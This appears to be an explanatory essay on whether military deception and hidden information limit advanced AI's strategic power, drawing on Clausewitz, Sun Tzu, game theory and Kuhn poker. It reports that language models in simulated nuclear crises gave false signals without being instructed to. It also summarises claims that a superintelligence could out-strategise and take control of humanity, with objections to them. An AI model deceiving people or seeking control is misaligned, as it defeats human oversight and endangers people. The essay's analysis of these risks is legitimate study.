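# Does deception in war limit the strategic power of advanced AI?

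## What fog of war, deception and hidden information mean

Fog of war is combatants' uncertainty about the enemy, their own forces and the situation. Military deception means deliberately causing an enemy to act, or fail to act, because of a false belief. Some military writers argue that war depends on deception and missing information, so no artificial intelligence (AI) system, however capable, can master it. Others reply that AI already beats the best human players at games of bluffing and hidden information, and that a capable system can exploit uncertainty better than its opponents can. The two sides often argue about different claims, because words like "uncertainty" and "limit" have several meanings.

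### Fog and friction

In *On War*, left unfinished at his death in 1831, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz estimated that three-fourths of what a commander must base decisions on is hidden in "clouds of great uncertainty". Some translators write "fog" for "clouds", but the phrase "fog of war" is not his. The historian Eugenia Kiesling found only four uses of the word "fog" in the book, two of them about actual weather. When Clausewitz uses fog as an image, he compares a commander's information to a twilight that, like fog or moonshine, makes things look larger and stranger than they are, so fog in this sense distorts things as well as hiding them.

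More reports do not always help a commander. He learns things piecemeal, and each new piece may unsettle his plan without giving him grounds for a better one, so his doubts can grow along with his knowledge. Clausewitz thought that most reports in war are false. An inexperienced officer is lucky if they contradict one another, because then he has to examine them. He is much worse off if one false report confirms the next and he decides in haste. Clausewitz was thinking more of fear and error than of enemy cunning, but a deceiver would aim for the same result.

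Clausewitz's theory relies far more on friction than on fog. Friction is his term for everything that makes simple things hard to carry out. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two easy stages before nightfall, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive at all. An army consists of thousands of people, any of whom can cause a delay. Unlike fog, which concerns what a commander knows, friction concerns what his army manages to do. The two overlap, because a mist that stops a messenger from reaching the general adds to both.

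The law professor Gary Corn, in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes the fog that comes from the complexity of combat from the fog that an enemy creates on purpose. The distinction matters for AI because better sensors and faster analysis may reduce the first kind, but an enemy who creates the second can notice when his methods stop working and try others.

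### What counts as deception

*Military Deception* (2012), the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for all the American services, defines deception as actions that deliberately mislead enemy decision makers and thereby cause them to act, or not act, in a specific way that helps the deceiver's mission. Planners ask what the target will see, what he will conclude from it, and what he will then do. The Pentagon restricts the distribution of a 2017 edition, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, but the U.S. Army's public *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) has the same definition. The Marine Corps has since adopted a looser definition, covering any "deliberate distortion of reality" that gives the deceiver an advantage, according to the news report *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024).

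The stricter definition is more useful here, because a general who believes a lie but does what he would have done anyway has lost nothing by it. The Army's planners likewise treat enemy sensors as a channel to the decision-maker, not normally as the target. Fooling an image classifier is therefore only a step towards deception, unless someone acts on its output or has let it make the decision.

People have long disagreed about how much deception matters in war. In *Sun Tzu on the Art of War*, translated by Lionel Giles in 1910, the ancient Chinese general Sun Tzu held that "all warfare is based on deception." He advised an army to seem unable to attack when it can, and far away when it is near. He reasoned that an enemy who does not know where the attack will come must prepare for it in several places, and that if he sends reinforcements everywhere, he will be weak everywhere. A smaller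 army that keeps its plans secret can then outnumber him at the place it chooses to attack.

Clausewitz had a low opinion of stratagem, his word for such trickery, mostly because of the time and troops it takes to do well. False orders and planted reports are easy to produce, but he thought they seldom achieve much at the level of whole campaigns. Moving real troops for show is more convincing, but the more convincing the show has to be, the more time and troops it takes. If the trick fails, those troops are missing from the decisive point. He concluded that a general needs a penetrating eye more than craftiness, and that stratagem suits the weak, who use it as a last resort.

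Clausewitz put surprise at the root of nearly all undertakings in war and granted that every attempt at surprise involves some stratagem, however small. He doubted only that elaborate deceptions were worth the resources they used. The U.S. Army still concedes that deception often consumes resources a commander could use directly against the enemy. But the resources required can change. In the Second World War, the American "Ghost Army" imitated real formations with inflatable vehicles and fake radio traffic, which took far fewer men than moving a real corps around. War on the Rocks' *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* summarises a study of 124 battles in which the deception scholar Barton Whaley found deception more effective than Clausewitz had suggested, chiefly where it produced surprise.

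### Hiding, showing, confusing, misleading

Military deception works by suppressing or amplifying signatures, the traces such as heat, radar echoes and radio traffic by which an enemy recognises a force. Suppressing signatures can make a force look smaller or conceal a weapon, while amplifying them can make it look larger or simulate a weapon it does not have. Most real deceptions do both at once. In Operation Bolo, over North Vietnam in 1967, Colonel Robin Olds wanted enemy fighters to mistake his F-4 Phantoms, which were good at air combat, for less agile F-105 bombers and attack. As War on the Rocks recounts, his pilots copied the bombers' radio chatter and procedures and carried the jamming pods the bombers normally used. The North Vietnamese lost seven aircraft and the Americans lost none.

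Another distinction concerns the state of mind the deceiver wants to produce. It goes back to Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, whose propositions on deception appeared in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Strategic Deception* (1980), a report from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School.

*Ambiguity-increasing* deception gives the enemy several plausible stories to worry about, so he delays or spreads his forces. Operation Bodyguard, the Allied cover plan of 1944, kept Hitler unsure whether the Allies would land in France, Norway or the Balkans. The U.S. Army recommends this type against commanders who are indecisive and avoid risk.

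*Ambiguity-decreasing* deception makes the enemy confident in a false belief. It is harder to plan, because the deceiver has to know what the target already believes and how information reaches them. It usually works by reinforcing an existing belief, since people are reluctant to change their minds. Hitler and his advisers expected the Allies to invade France at the Pas de Calais. The Allies learned this from intercepted messages and reconnaissance, and reinforced the expectation before landing in Normandy.

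Neither type is easy to defeat by adding sources. Deception generally gets harder as the target gains more channels for checking a story, but the more of those channels the deceiver corrupts, the more firmly the target will believe the story. The Army's manual calls this Jones' dilemma, after the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones. A deceiver who corrupts several channels deliberately creates Clausewitz's worst case, in which false reports agree with one another.

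General suspicion does not solve the problem either, because a target who knows he may be facing a deceiver can disbelieve the truth. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft got lost and came down in Belgium carrying real plans for attacking Belgium and Holland. According to the Army's account, the Belgian authorities thought the papers were a plant because no one could be that careless. Before the 1973 war, Egypt mobilised its reservists twenty-three times without attacking, and by the time a source gave the Israelis the true date, nobody believed him. Any rule for catching lies therefore has to be judged by the true reports it rejects as well as the lies it catches.

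### Two mountain passes

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, divides missing information differently. Suppose a commander must stop an enemy column from crossing a mountain range with two passes, north and south. He has enough troops to hold one pass, but only if he keeps them together.

In one version of the story, the commander knows the map and the column's size and purpose, but not which of the two passes it has already set out for. This is *imperfect information*, which means that a player does not know everything that has happened in the game so far, such as which cards the opponent was dealt. The commander can still list both possibilities, assign a probability to each and revise the probabilities when a scout reports dust on the northern road.

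Suppose his map leaves out a third pass. He posts his troops in the north, puts lookouts in the south, sees nothing and is certain that the enemy has stayed at home. He is wrong, although nobody has lied to him. This is *incomplete information*: a player does not know the game itself, such as the opponent's aims, forces or options. He could instead have been unaware of a new weapon, or that the enemy only wanted to draw troops away from the coast.

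The boundary is less firm than the two stories suggest. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to turn many games of incomplete information into games of imperfect information. His method treats the unknown facts as if chance had settled them before play began, without the player seeing the result. A commander who thinks there may be a third pass, with say a one in ten chance, can use this method because he can add the pass to his list of possibilities and give it a probability. The method doesn't help a commander who has never thought of a third pass, because he can't assign a probability to it.

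Much of the argument about AI concerns that last commander. *Military Deception*, a War on the Rocks article on AI as a tool for deceivers, claims that any method of combining reports depends on its built-in assumptions, and that if those are wrong they will mislead even a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human). That conditional claim is hard to dispute, since a commander who reasons correctly from a map with two passes will guard two passes. But it leaves open how long a more capable mind would trust the map. Such a mind might notice that a river has to leave the range somewhere, or that the enemy has bought snowshoes, and suspect that the map is missing a pass.

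### Playing well without knowing

The contest over the passes is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. The column either gets across or it does not. Wars as a whole are seldom zero-sum, since both sides can lose from escalation or gain from a settlement, but many single engagements come close.

Assume that the commander knows of both passes, that they are equally good for the enemy and that a guarded pass always holds. If he has a habit of guarding the north, an enemy who learns of it will go south every time. The commander does better to toss a coin. A plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. With a fair coin, he has no habit for the enemy to learn, so he stops the column half the time on average, whatever the enemy does and however well the enemy understands him.

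The enemy can reason in the same way and toss a coin of his own. The two coin tosses then form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only his own. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average result that each side can guarantee itself is called the *value of the game*. Here it is an even chance of stopping the column or of crossing. To do better than the value, a player needs an opponent who makes mistakes. Sun Tzu made a similar point about war in general when he wrote that a good fighter can secure himself against defeat, but the enemy has to give him the chance to win.

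### Limited how, and compared with whom?

*Strategic power* means the ability to get one's way in a conflict against an opponent who resists. Deception might limit an AI system's strategic power in two different ways.

A *hard limit* is a ceiling on results that no gain in intelligence can raise while information and forces stay the same. The coin-tossing enemy imposes one. If the coin is fair and nobody sees it land, even the cleverest defender stops the column only half the time. Sun Tzu promised something similar to any army that concealed its dispositions, which he said would be safe even from "the machinations of the wisest brains". The condition that information and forces stay the same matters because one scout on the right ridge or a second garrison would lift the ceiling, and a cleverer commander may be better at placing scouts and raising garrisons.

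A *handicap* is a disadvantage that shrinks as a system becomes more capable or better trained. Suppose a defender uses software that estimates troop numbers by counting campfires, but the software was never trained on fires lit by two men to imitate a battalion. Such fires will badly fool it, perhaps for weeks. But it could detect the deception once it had been trained on examples of these fires, or was capable enough to infer from the lack of food supplies that the battalions were fake.

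Either claim also needs a standard of comparison. The coin-tossing defender does half as well as a perfectly informed one, who would stop the column every time. By that standard every general in history has been severely limited, so it is little use for judging AI in particular. An AI system does as well against a truly random enemy as a human commander with the same troops and reports, since each stops the column half the time. The AI may do much better than the human if the enemy is less random than he thinks, because a better analyst can find his habits. That advantage may vanish against a rival AI. If both systems randomise well enough to leave no habits to find, each would get only the value of the game, and the outcome would depend on who had more troops, better scouts or the more complete map.

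## The argument that deception limits AI, and the argument against it

Sam Tangredi, a retired U.S. Navy captain, made the case that deception limits AI in *Sun Tzu Versus AI* (2021), an article for *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. He thought the Pentagon was rushing to buy AI without asking what would happen when an enemy lied to it. His argument has five steps:

1. War runs on deception.
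2. AI depends on accurate data.
3. The companies that build commercial AI assume that nobody is lying to it.
4. A capable enemy will corrupt the data.
5. So, between sides of roughly equal power, the one with the truest data wins, not the one with the best algorithm.

Tangredi takes the opening premise from Sun Tzu. He argues that AI depends on data because it works by comparing new information with a large body of past data until it finds an approximate fit. False inputs therefore produce false outputs, however fast the computer is.

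Tangredi suggests an experiment in which people who have never played tennis log in to a shopping site and click on rackets, balls and tennis clothes. The shop's marketing software will soon list them as tennis players, as will the software of other firms that buy their data. He thinks that without a sensor to detect whether they ever step onto a court, the software's recommendations are no better than human guesswork.

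Companies had little reason to plan for deception, because their business depends on customers and suppliers mostly telling the truth. American forces were out of practice at countering it. Since 1991 they had fought Iraq, Serbia, the Taliban and Libya, none of which could fool the American sensor network. Tangredi thought China and Russia could. He wanted the Pentagon to spend at least as much on sensors as on AI, and to ask three questions before buying any system. Will its data be available when an enemy is trying to cut them off? Will the system still help if the data are incomplete or partly wrong? Can its designers make it anticipate and identify deception?

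He still took AI seriously. A month later, in *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) counted it among the technologies likely to dominate the next several decades.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Tangredi's article supports two conclusions. In places he limits his claim to commercial AI "in its current state of development", and he allows that AI could help judge whether information is accurate if its designers assumed that all information might be manipulated. On this weak reading, the AI of 2021 was easy to fool and the Pentagon should not have bought it off the shelf. Elsewhere he writes that if the character of war is deception, "that, too, AI cannot change." On this strong reading, no AI could overcome deception, however capable it became.

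The weak reading depends on the premises about data, commercial design and an enemy who corrupts the data. It doesn't depend on Sun Tzu's claim that all warfare is based on deception, since a buyer only has to expect that this particular enemy will lie. The strong reading covers every serious war, so it does depend on that claim. The premise about commercial AI doesn't support the strong reading, because it describes a design choice that a military developer could reverse. The strong reading instead depends on the claim that no possible design could detect enough of the deception.

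A report from Harvard's Belfer Center on attacks against AI partly supports that claim. It argues that the weaknesses attackers exploit are inherent in the algorithms, so programmers can't fix them like ordinary bugs. *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?* (Jatho, Fox and Kroll, 2022) likewise calls deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, distinctly vulnerable to deception. But even a weakness shared by all of today's neural networks would be a handicap rather than a lasting limit if a later design lacked it.

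Joel Brenner, a former head of U.S. counterintelligence policy, thinks in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that surprise would persist even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean humanlike AI more powerful than any human brain. His practical reasons are that data on countries like North Korea are hard to get, AI is producing fakes on a massive scale, and a system trained on the past will tend to miss what has never happened before. In 1962, for example, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had put no offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner also has a reason of principle, that the future is not fixed. Small errors of observation ruin long-range weather forecasts, and governments, unlike the weather, react to how others respond to them.

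This is a good argument that AI will never predict the future with certainty, but it gives little reason to think AI will do worse than people, who also face a future that isn't fixed. Human analysts misjudged Cuba, and Brenner himself expects weather forecasts to keep improving without ever becoming certain. Gallitelli (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that purely mathematical models cannot capture war's uncertainty and friction. This leaves a similar gap, because a model that misses much of what happens in war may still miss less than the enemy's staff does.

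### What Tangredi's premises could mean

"War runs on deception" could mean that every war contains some deception, which even Clausewitz granted, or that deception usually decides who wins. Tangredi's own history counts against the second reading, because he describes wars in which one side knew so much more that the other could hardly deceive it. Historians could test this reading by comparing campaigns with and without major deceptions, between armies of similar strength. Even if deception does usually decide who wins, AI might help one army cope with it much better than another without being able to abolish it.

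AI depends on accurate data only in a loose sense, because it can work with false data if the errors follow a pattern that it can discover. Suppose a commander can guard only one of two mountain passes, and his scout is wrong nine times in ten about which one the enemy will use. If the commander knows this, he can guard the other pass. A scout who is right half the time would be useless to him. A clever deceiver will therefore try to leave no pattern. Testers could measure how much false data a system tolerates by raising the share of planted reports until its decisions became worse than those of a human staff with the same reports.

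Shopping sites may assume honest customers, but spam filters and card-fraud detectors are also commercial AI, and their designers expect deception. These exceptions are consistent with Tangredi's claim, which was only that "much" of corporate AI ignores deception. They suggest that the tennis trick works because a wasted advertisement costs the shop almost nothing, so it has little reason to pay for a system that checks. Whether a given military system has the same flaw depends on whether its developers trained and tested it against people trying to fool it, which their test records would show.

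A capable enemy will certainly corrupt some of the data, but the strong reading holds only if he corrupts nearly all of it, or at least every part a system could use to check the rest. Armed forces are interested in trying to corrupt such data. A year after Tangredi's article, the U.S. Naval Institute published a proposal to update dazzle camouflage, the paint schemes that once confused submarine captains about a ship's heading, to work against image-recognition software. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) also mentions poisoned data, spoofed signals and camouflage that works across several parts of the electromagnetic spectrum.

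However, the research organisation RAND found that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the U.S. military than academic work implies, because the attacker needs a lot of knowledge and often has no practical way to carry them out. RAND also found that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, which supports Tangredi's advice to invest in sensors. But it found that ordinary methods of deception are often cheaper and more effective than attacks on the algorithm, and an enemy can use them to corrupt data too. The best evidence would come from exercises in which a team with a realistic budget and no inside knowledge tries to fool a whole network of sensors by any means it chooses.

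Even if all four premises are true, Tangredi's conclusion does not follow from them. An algorithm is useless without good data, but when both sides have good data, the better algorithm matters. A better algorithm may also give one side more accurate data by spotting planted reports or working out where the next sensor should go. Wargame organisers could vary the data and the algorithm separately to see which changes the result more.

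### Four reasons to expect thicker fog

Zach Hughes, a U.S. Air Force pilot, had reached a similar view the year before in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020). He gave four reasons why AI is likely to thicken the fog of war, only one of which concerns deception.

Hughes first argues that new technology tends to make organisations stronger while demanding more of the people in them. As fighter aircraft became easier to fly, air forces gave pilots radar and missiles to operate, and later guided weapons and electronic attack. Similarly, he expects that a soldier who uses AI to sort reports will be given more to do and won't see the situation more clearly.

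AI also brings an unfamiliar way of thinking to the battlefield. Hughes cites a RAND wargame in which the machines were likely to press their advantage when a human player withdrew forces to calm a crisis. When a player moved forces forward only to show determination, the machines tended to treat this as an imminent threat and attack. Players had to guess what the enemy intended, how the enemy's AI interpreted their actions, and how their own AI might misinterpret everyone's.

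Hypersonic missiles and the directed-energy weapons that might stop them leave very little time to respond, so a human who must approve each shot may end up approving whatever the machine recommends.

Finally, AI makes deception easier and more sophisticated, and gives deceivers new systems to fool. Researchers used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph sign. Others painted a small turtle so that an algorithm consistently identified it as a rifle. Hughes worries most about an enemy who makes harmless things look like targets. He expects better data, testing and engineering to remove some but not all of these weaknesses.

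More fog of war does not necessarily make AI less powerful. If both armies use such systems, both will have overloaded soldiers and hasty approvals, and Hughes gives no reason why the army with the more capable system should suffer more. Newer evidence also weakens his argument that AI thinks in an unfamiliar way, looking for statistical correlations where a person would imagine another mind. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed language models in simulated nuclear crises, where they predicted their opponents' actions and reasoned about their opponents' reasoning.

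### The case that a better strategist gains from uncertainty

The opposing argument has no single author. Pieced together from several writers, it runs like this:

1. Deceiving an enemy and seeing through his deceptions are strategic problems, and a better strategist will solve them better.
2. Systems trained to win learn to bluff and to discount bluffs.
3. Enemies deceive human commanders too.
4. The less each side knows, the more mistakes there are for the better player to avoid and exploit.
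5. So uncertainty may widen the better player's lead.

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill of the U.S. Army War College and Dustin Blair of U.S. Army Cyber Command predict that advanced AI will have "strategic acuity", meaning that its judgements in some complex domains will be far more creative and effective than any human's. One of their reasons is that AI finds patterns too faint for people to notice in masses of data. Another is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero used self-play to surpass human players at chess, shogi and Go within hours.

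Self-play partly answers Tangredi's argument, because a system that generates its own training games leaves the enemy no training data to corrupt. But the system still needs rules to play by. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, shogi and Go, whereas a simulation of war leaves out whatever its designers don't know about the enemy. Both players can also see the full position in those games, so they are weak evidence about deception. Hill and Blair's only example with a hidden enemy is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the computer strategy game StarCraft II.

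Hill and Blair worry most that commanders will not understand the plans that AI proposes. In 1863 General Sherman thought Grant's plan to march on Vicksburg without supply lines was reckless, but it worked. Since an AI may be unable to explain such a plan in time, Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed systems check one another, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. This would catch many faults in individual systems, but it might not catch an enemy who showed all of them the same false evidence, a possibility that Hill and Blair do not discuss.

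In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) relies more on games with hidden information: poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2, a team battle game. In the two computer games, the AI had the same information and units as its human opponents, so he credits its victories to better command and control. After facing AlphaStar, the StarCraft II AI, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz realised how much he relied on forcing mistakes, which works badly against an opponent that makes few careless ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 system won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games.

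Scharre also notes that both systems relied heavily on precise small-unit fighting, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning, so their winning scores are weaker evidence of strategic skill than they appear. OpenAI's researchers had to rework their model whenever the makers of Dota 2 added characters or items. When an audience gave the model a poor set of characters, it kept using its familiar tactics, which didn't suit those characters. Scharre expects such brittleness to be a serious problem in war, where the enemy's possible actions are open-ended.

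*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes how a lead could grow through deception itself. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose an army leaves a bridge standing so that the enemy will route his supplies over it, and the harm appears only at his fifth decision. An enemy who can reliably think four decisions ahead will use the bridge, and one who can think six ahead will not. The side that plans deeper can therefore set traps that the other cannot avoid. Pruet and colleagues expect this advantage to arrive in jumps, as planning depth passes the depth of typical traps. However, they do not measure planning depth in real operations, and they list AI's performance under deception as an open question. Planning deeper also helps only if the planner has an accurate picture of the situation.

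Writers on superintelligence make the strongest claims about AI's strategic power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 8*, lists "strategizing" among the superpowers that could help an AI take control of the world. Strategizing means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, and Bostrom measures it relative to the abilities of other agents. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, hold that superintelligences would crush humanity as easily as algorithms beat the best humans at chess.

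Chess is a poor comparison because both players can see the whole board. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's 2025 review of their book. That comparison is more useful because the cavalry do not know that machine guns exist. If a superintelligence invented weapons that nobody had imagined, humans would likewise be the side with incomplete information. Some military writers agree about the scale of the threat. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon and describes a scenario in which it fractures a society's shared sense of reality.

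Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or billions of other capable AI agents, could stop a very clever system. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in the book, which says that some systems are too complex for any intelligence to predict in detail, but also that a superintelligence would master living organisms. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* adds that markets and societies would adapt to whatever an AI did. These are good objections to the idea that an AI could easily defeat everyone at once, but an AI would need far less foresight to beat a rival army more often than a human staff could.

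### What the reply takes for granted

Deception is a strategic problem that reasoning alone cannot solve. However clever their planners were, the Allies needed intercepted messages to learn where Hitler expected them to land. To measure what reasoning adds, researchers could give an AI and a group of human planners the same intelligence file and have each try to deceive the same opposing staff.

Bluffing and discounting bluffs are separate skills, and a system can be good at the first but bad at the second. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the models gave false signals about their intentions, although nobody had told them to deceive. The paper suggests that they probably learned this from human writing. If so, the result shows that AI can bluff, but not that training a system to win teaches it to bluff. A good test would score both skills and change the rules partway through, because a real enemy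 need not follow the rules that a system has practised.

Human commanders are easy to deceive. Brenner's own examples include Israel's military intelligence chief in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal despite ample evidence that it intended to. But AI may believe different lies rather than fewer. An AI image classifier has mistaken a painted model turtle for a rifle, an error few people would make. An enemy who discovers that he is facing an AI can change his lies to suit it, so a fair comparison between an AI and a human staff would give the deceiver time to adapt to each. It would also count the true reports that each rejects.

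The premise about mistakes is the hardest to judge without mathematics. Hidden information gives a better player more mistakes to exploit, but it also increases the role of luck and lets a weaker player protect himself by being unpredictable. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose a significant share of the time. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested in *War on the Rocks* that AI may also help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. The better player's remaining lead depends largely on how close the weaker player comes to ideal random play. Mathematicians can calculate this ideal exactly for simple games.

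## How much a better player can gain when information is hidden

In an essay for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to unpredictable opponents. His main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would fall, but if French and British generals had seen through the plan sooner and sent troops towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but Weisiger thinks that plan would still have been a gamble.

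Game theory supports him as long as the opponent is unpredictable. It can also show how much a better player gains against a predictable opponent.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which each side has a finite number of possible plans. He proved that every such game has a value, V. The first player has a mixed strategy that earns him at least V on average, whatever his opponent does, and the opponent has a mixed strategy that holds him to at most V. If *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies and *u*(*x*, *y*) is what the first player wins on average, then

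max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = V.

On the left, the first player has to announce his strategy, and the opponent picks the reply that hurts him most. In the middle, the opponent has to announce first. Von Neumann proved that announcing first is no disadvantage, provided that the players announce only their probabilities and keep each random draw secret. A spy who steals the enemy's whole doctrine therefore gains nothing if the doctrine is an optimal mixed strategy and he cannot see the random draws.

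This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. However intelligent a player is, he can't win more than V on average against an opponent who plays optimally, and the opponent doesn't need great intelligence to do so once somebody has worked out the strategy for him. But if the player himself plays optimally, no deception by his opponent can push his average winnings below V.

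V depends on the forces and the terrain, so it can heavily favour one side. If a guarded mountain pass holds only 80% of the time, a commander who must choose which of two passes to guard can stop the column 40% of the time, down from 50% if a guarded pass always held, and thinking harder won't improve that. Weisiger makes a similar point about modern battlefields, where defenders disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. He expects that an AGI able to simulate the battle accurately would find the route through the defences with the fewest losses, but that the attacker would still suffer heavy losses.

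### Noticing a habit and having a sensor

Matching pennies is the same game as guarding the passes, with simpler scoring. One player hides a coin, and the other guesses whether it is heads or tails up. The guesser wins 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. If the hider tosses a fair coin each time, either guess wins half the time, so even a superintelligent guesser averages 0.

Suppose the hider shows heads 60% of the time. A guesser who notices can always say heads. He then wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, an average gain of 0.2 a round. But a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so he learns very little from ten rounds. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 200 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the habit. The guesser can start betting on heads before he is sure, because he breaks even on average if the coin is fair, but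 few armies meet the same enemy in the same situation 200 times.

If the guesser now has a sensor that reads the hidden coin correctly with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, he can average *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 by always following it, whatever the hider does. If the hider tosses a fair coin, the guesser can't do better than follow the sensor, so the value of the game is 2*q* − 1. A sensor that is right 75% of the time raises the value from 0 to 0.5, and a perfect one raises it to 1.

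The sensor can also make cleverness redundant. If the hider still favours heads 60% of the time and the sensor is right 75% of the time, the guesser gains nothing from knowing about the habit. Even when the sensor shows tails, tails is twice as likely as heads, so he should follow the sensor anyway. Better information raises the limit on how often the guesser can win this game, and cleverness helps raise it only if it leads to better information, as it might if a cleverer player built or placed a better sensor.

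### Bluffing with three cards

Matching pennies has no bluffing, because neither player sees anything that he could misrepresent. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player may bet one more chip or pass. If he bets, the second player can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose the chip he has already put in. If the first player passes, the second may also pass or bet. If the second player bets, the first has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

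Nobody should call with the Jack, which can't win, or fold the King, which can't lose. Kuhn worked out how to make the less obvious decisions. The first player has a family of optimal strategies, one for each value of a number *a* between 0 and 1/3, while the second player has only one.

| Player | Card | Optimal play |
|---|---|---|
| First | Jack | Bets with probability *a*; otherwise passes, then folds to a bet |
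| First | Queen | Passes; calls a bet with probability *a* + 1/3 |
| First | King | Bets with probability 3*a*; otherwise passes, then calls a bet |
| Second | Jack | Bets with probability 1/3 after a pass; folds to a bet |
| Second | Queen | Passes after a pass; calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
| Second | King | Always bets or calls |

A bet with the Jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the other player folds. The second player bluffs with one third of his Jacks because that rate makes calling no better or worse than folding for a first player who holds the Queen. If the first player passes with the Queen and then faces a bet, he must risk one more chip to win the three already on the table. The second player always bets the King, so if he also bets a third of his Jacks, one bet in four is a bluff. A first player who calls then wins three chips once for every three times he loses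 one, so he breaks even. If the second player bluffed more often, the first could profit by always calling. If he bluffed less often, the first could safely fold, and the second would win less with his King.

Bluffing in Kuhn's poker game requires no psychology, although Kuhn observed that people think of it as psychological and therefore beyond the reach of mathematics. The first player can know exactly how often the second player bluffs and still be unable to exploit this, because he doesn't know whether a particular bet is a bluff.

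How much a player can gain by bluffing depends on how much they must stake on the bluff. Kuhn also solved versions of the game with larger bets. When the bet is twice the opening stake, the first player never bluffs and the second bets only with the King. Clausewitz made a similar point about war when he complained that stratagems tie up troops.

When both sides play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this to the disadvantage of acting first. A superintelligence playing first would lose at the same rate to anyone who followed the second player's half of the table.

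### What a timid opponent gives away

Suppose the second player always folds the Queen to a bet but otherwise plays optimally. If the first player keeps to one of his optimal strategies, which protect him from larger losses, he still loses 1/18 a hand and gains nothing from the mistake. As Hoehn, Southey and colleagues explain in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (2005), the same is true of every mistake in Kuhn poker except the obvious ones, such as folding the King.

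To profit, the first player should bet every time he holds the Jack, because the second player now always folds the Queen to a bet. For the same reason, he should stop betting the King and pass instead, which also gives the second player a chance to bluff with the Jack. With the Queen, he can pass and fold to any bet. On average he then loses 1/2 with the Jack, loses 1/3 with the Queen and wins 7/6 with the King. The three cards are equally likely, so he earns 1/9 of a chip per hand. The second player's bad habit in one situation has let him go from losing on average to winning, and the improvement of 1/6 of a chip per hand is three times as large as his original loss.

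### Setting a trap for a clever player

A player who exploits an opponent's habit becomes exploitable himself. A strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays the best response to it. An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero. The first player's new strategy bluffs with every Jack and folds every Queen to a bet, so the second player's best response is to call with every Queen and bluff with every Jack. By Kuhn's table of payoffs, the first player then loses 1/2 a hand on average. He would lose only 1/18 if both players played optimally, so the new strategy's exploitability is 4/9.

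The second player may only have been pretending to be timid. Folding every Queen costs him nothing while the first player still plays optimally. Once the first player changes his play to exploit the habit, the pretence costs the second player 1/6 of a chip per hand. When the second player drops the pretence, he gains 4/9 of a chip per hand, so three hands recover the cost of eight hands of pretending. A more capable first player would notice the change sooner, but the deception works only on a player capable enough to spot the false habit.

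A player who exploits an opponent's mistakes can reduce his own risk. In Kuhn poker, if he calls with the Queen a third of the time instead of never, he still earns 1/9 from the timid player, but his worst case improves from −1/2 to −7/18. Some mistakes can be exploited without any risk. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives the example of a tic-tac-toe player who opens in the corner instead of the centre because he expects this opponent to answer badly. Perfect play from a corner still guarantees a draw, so he loses nothing if he is wrong. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, define the general aim as profiting from an opponent's errors while guaranteeing at least the value of the game. This is impossible in matching pennies, because the other side can exploit any departure from 50/50 random play.

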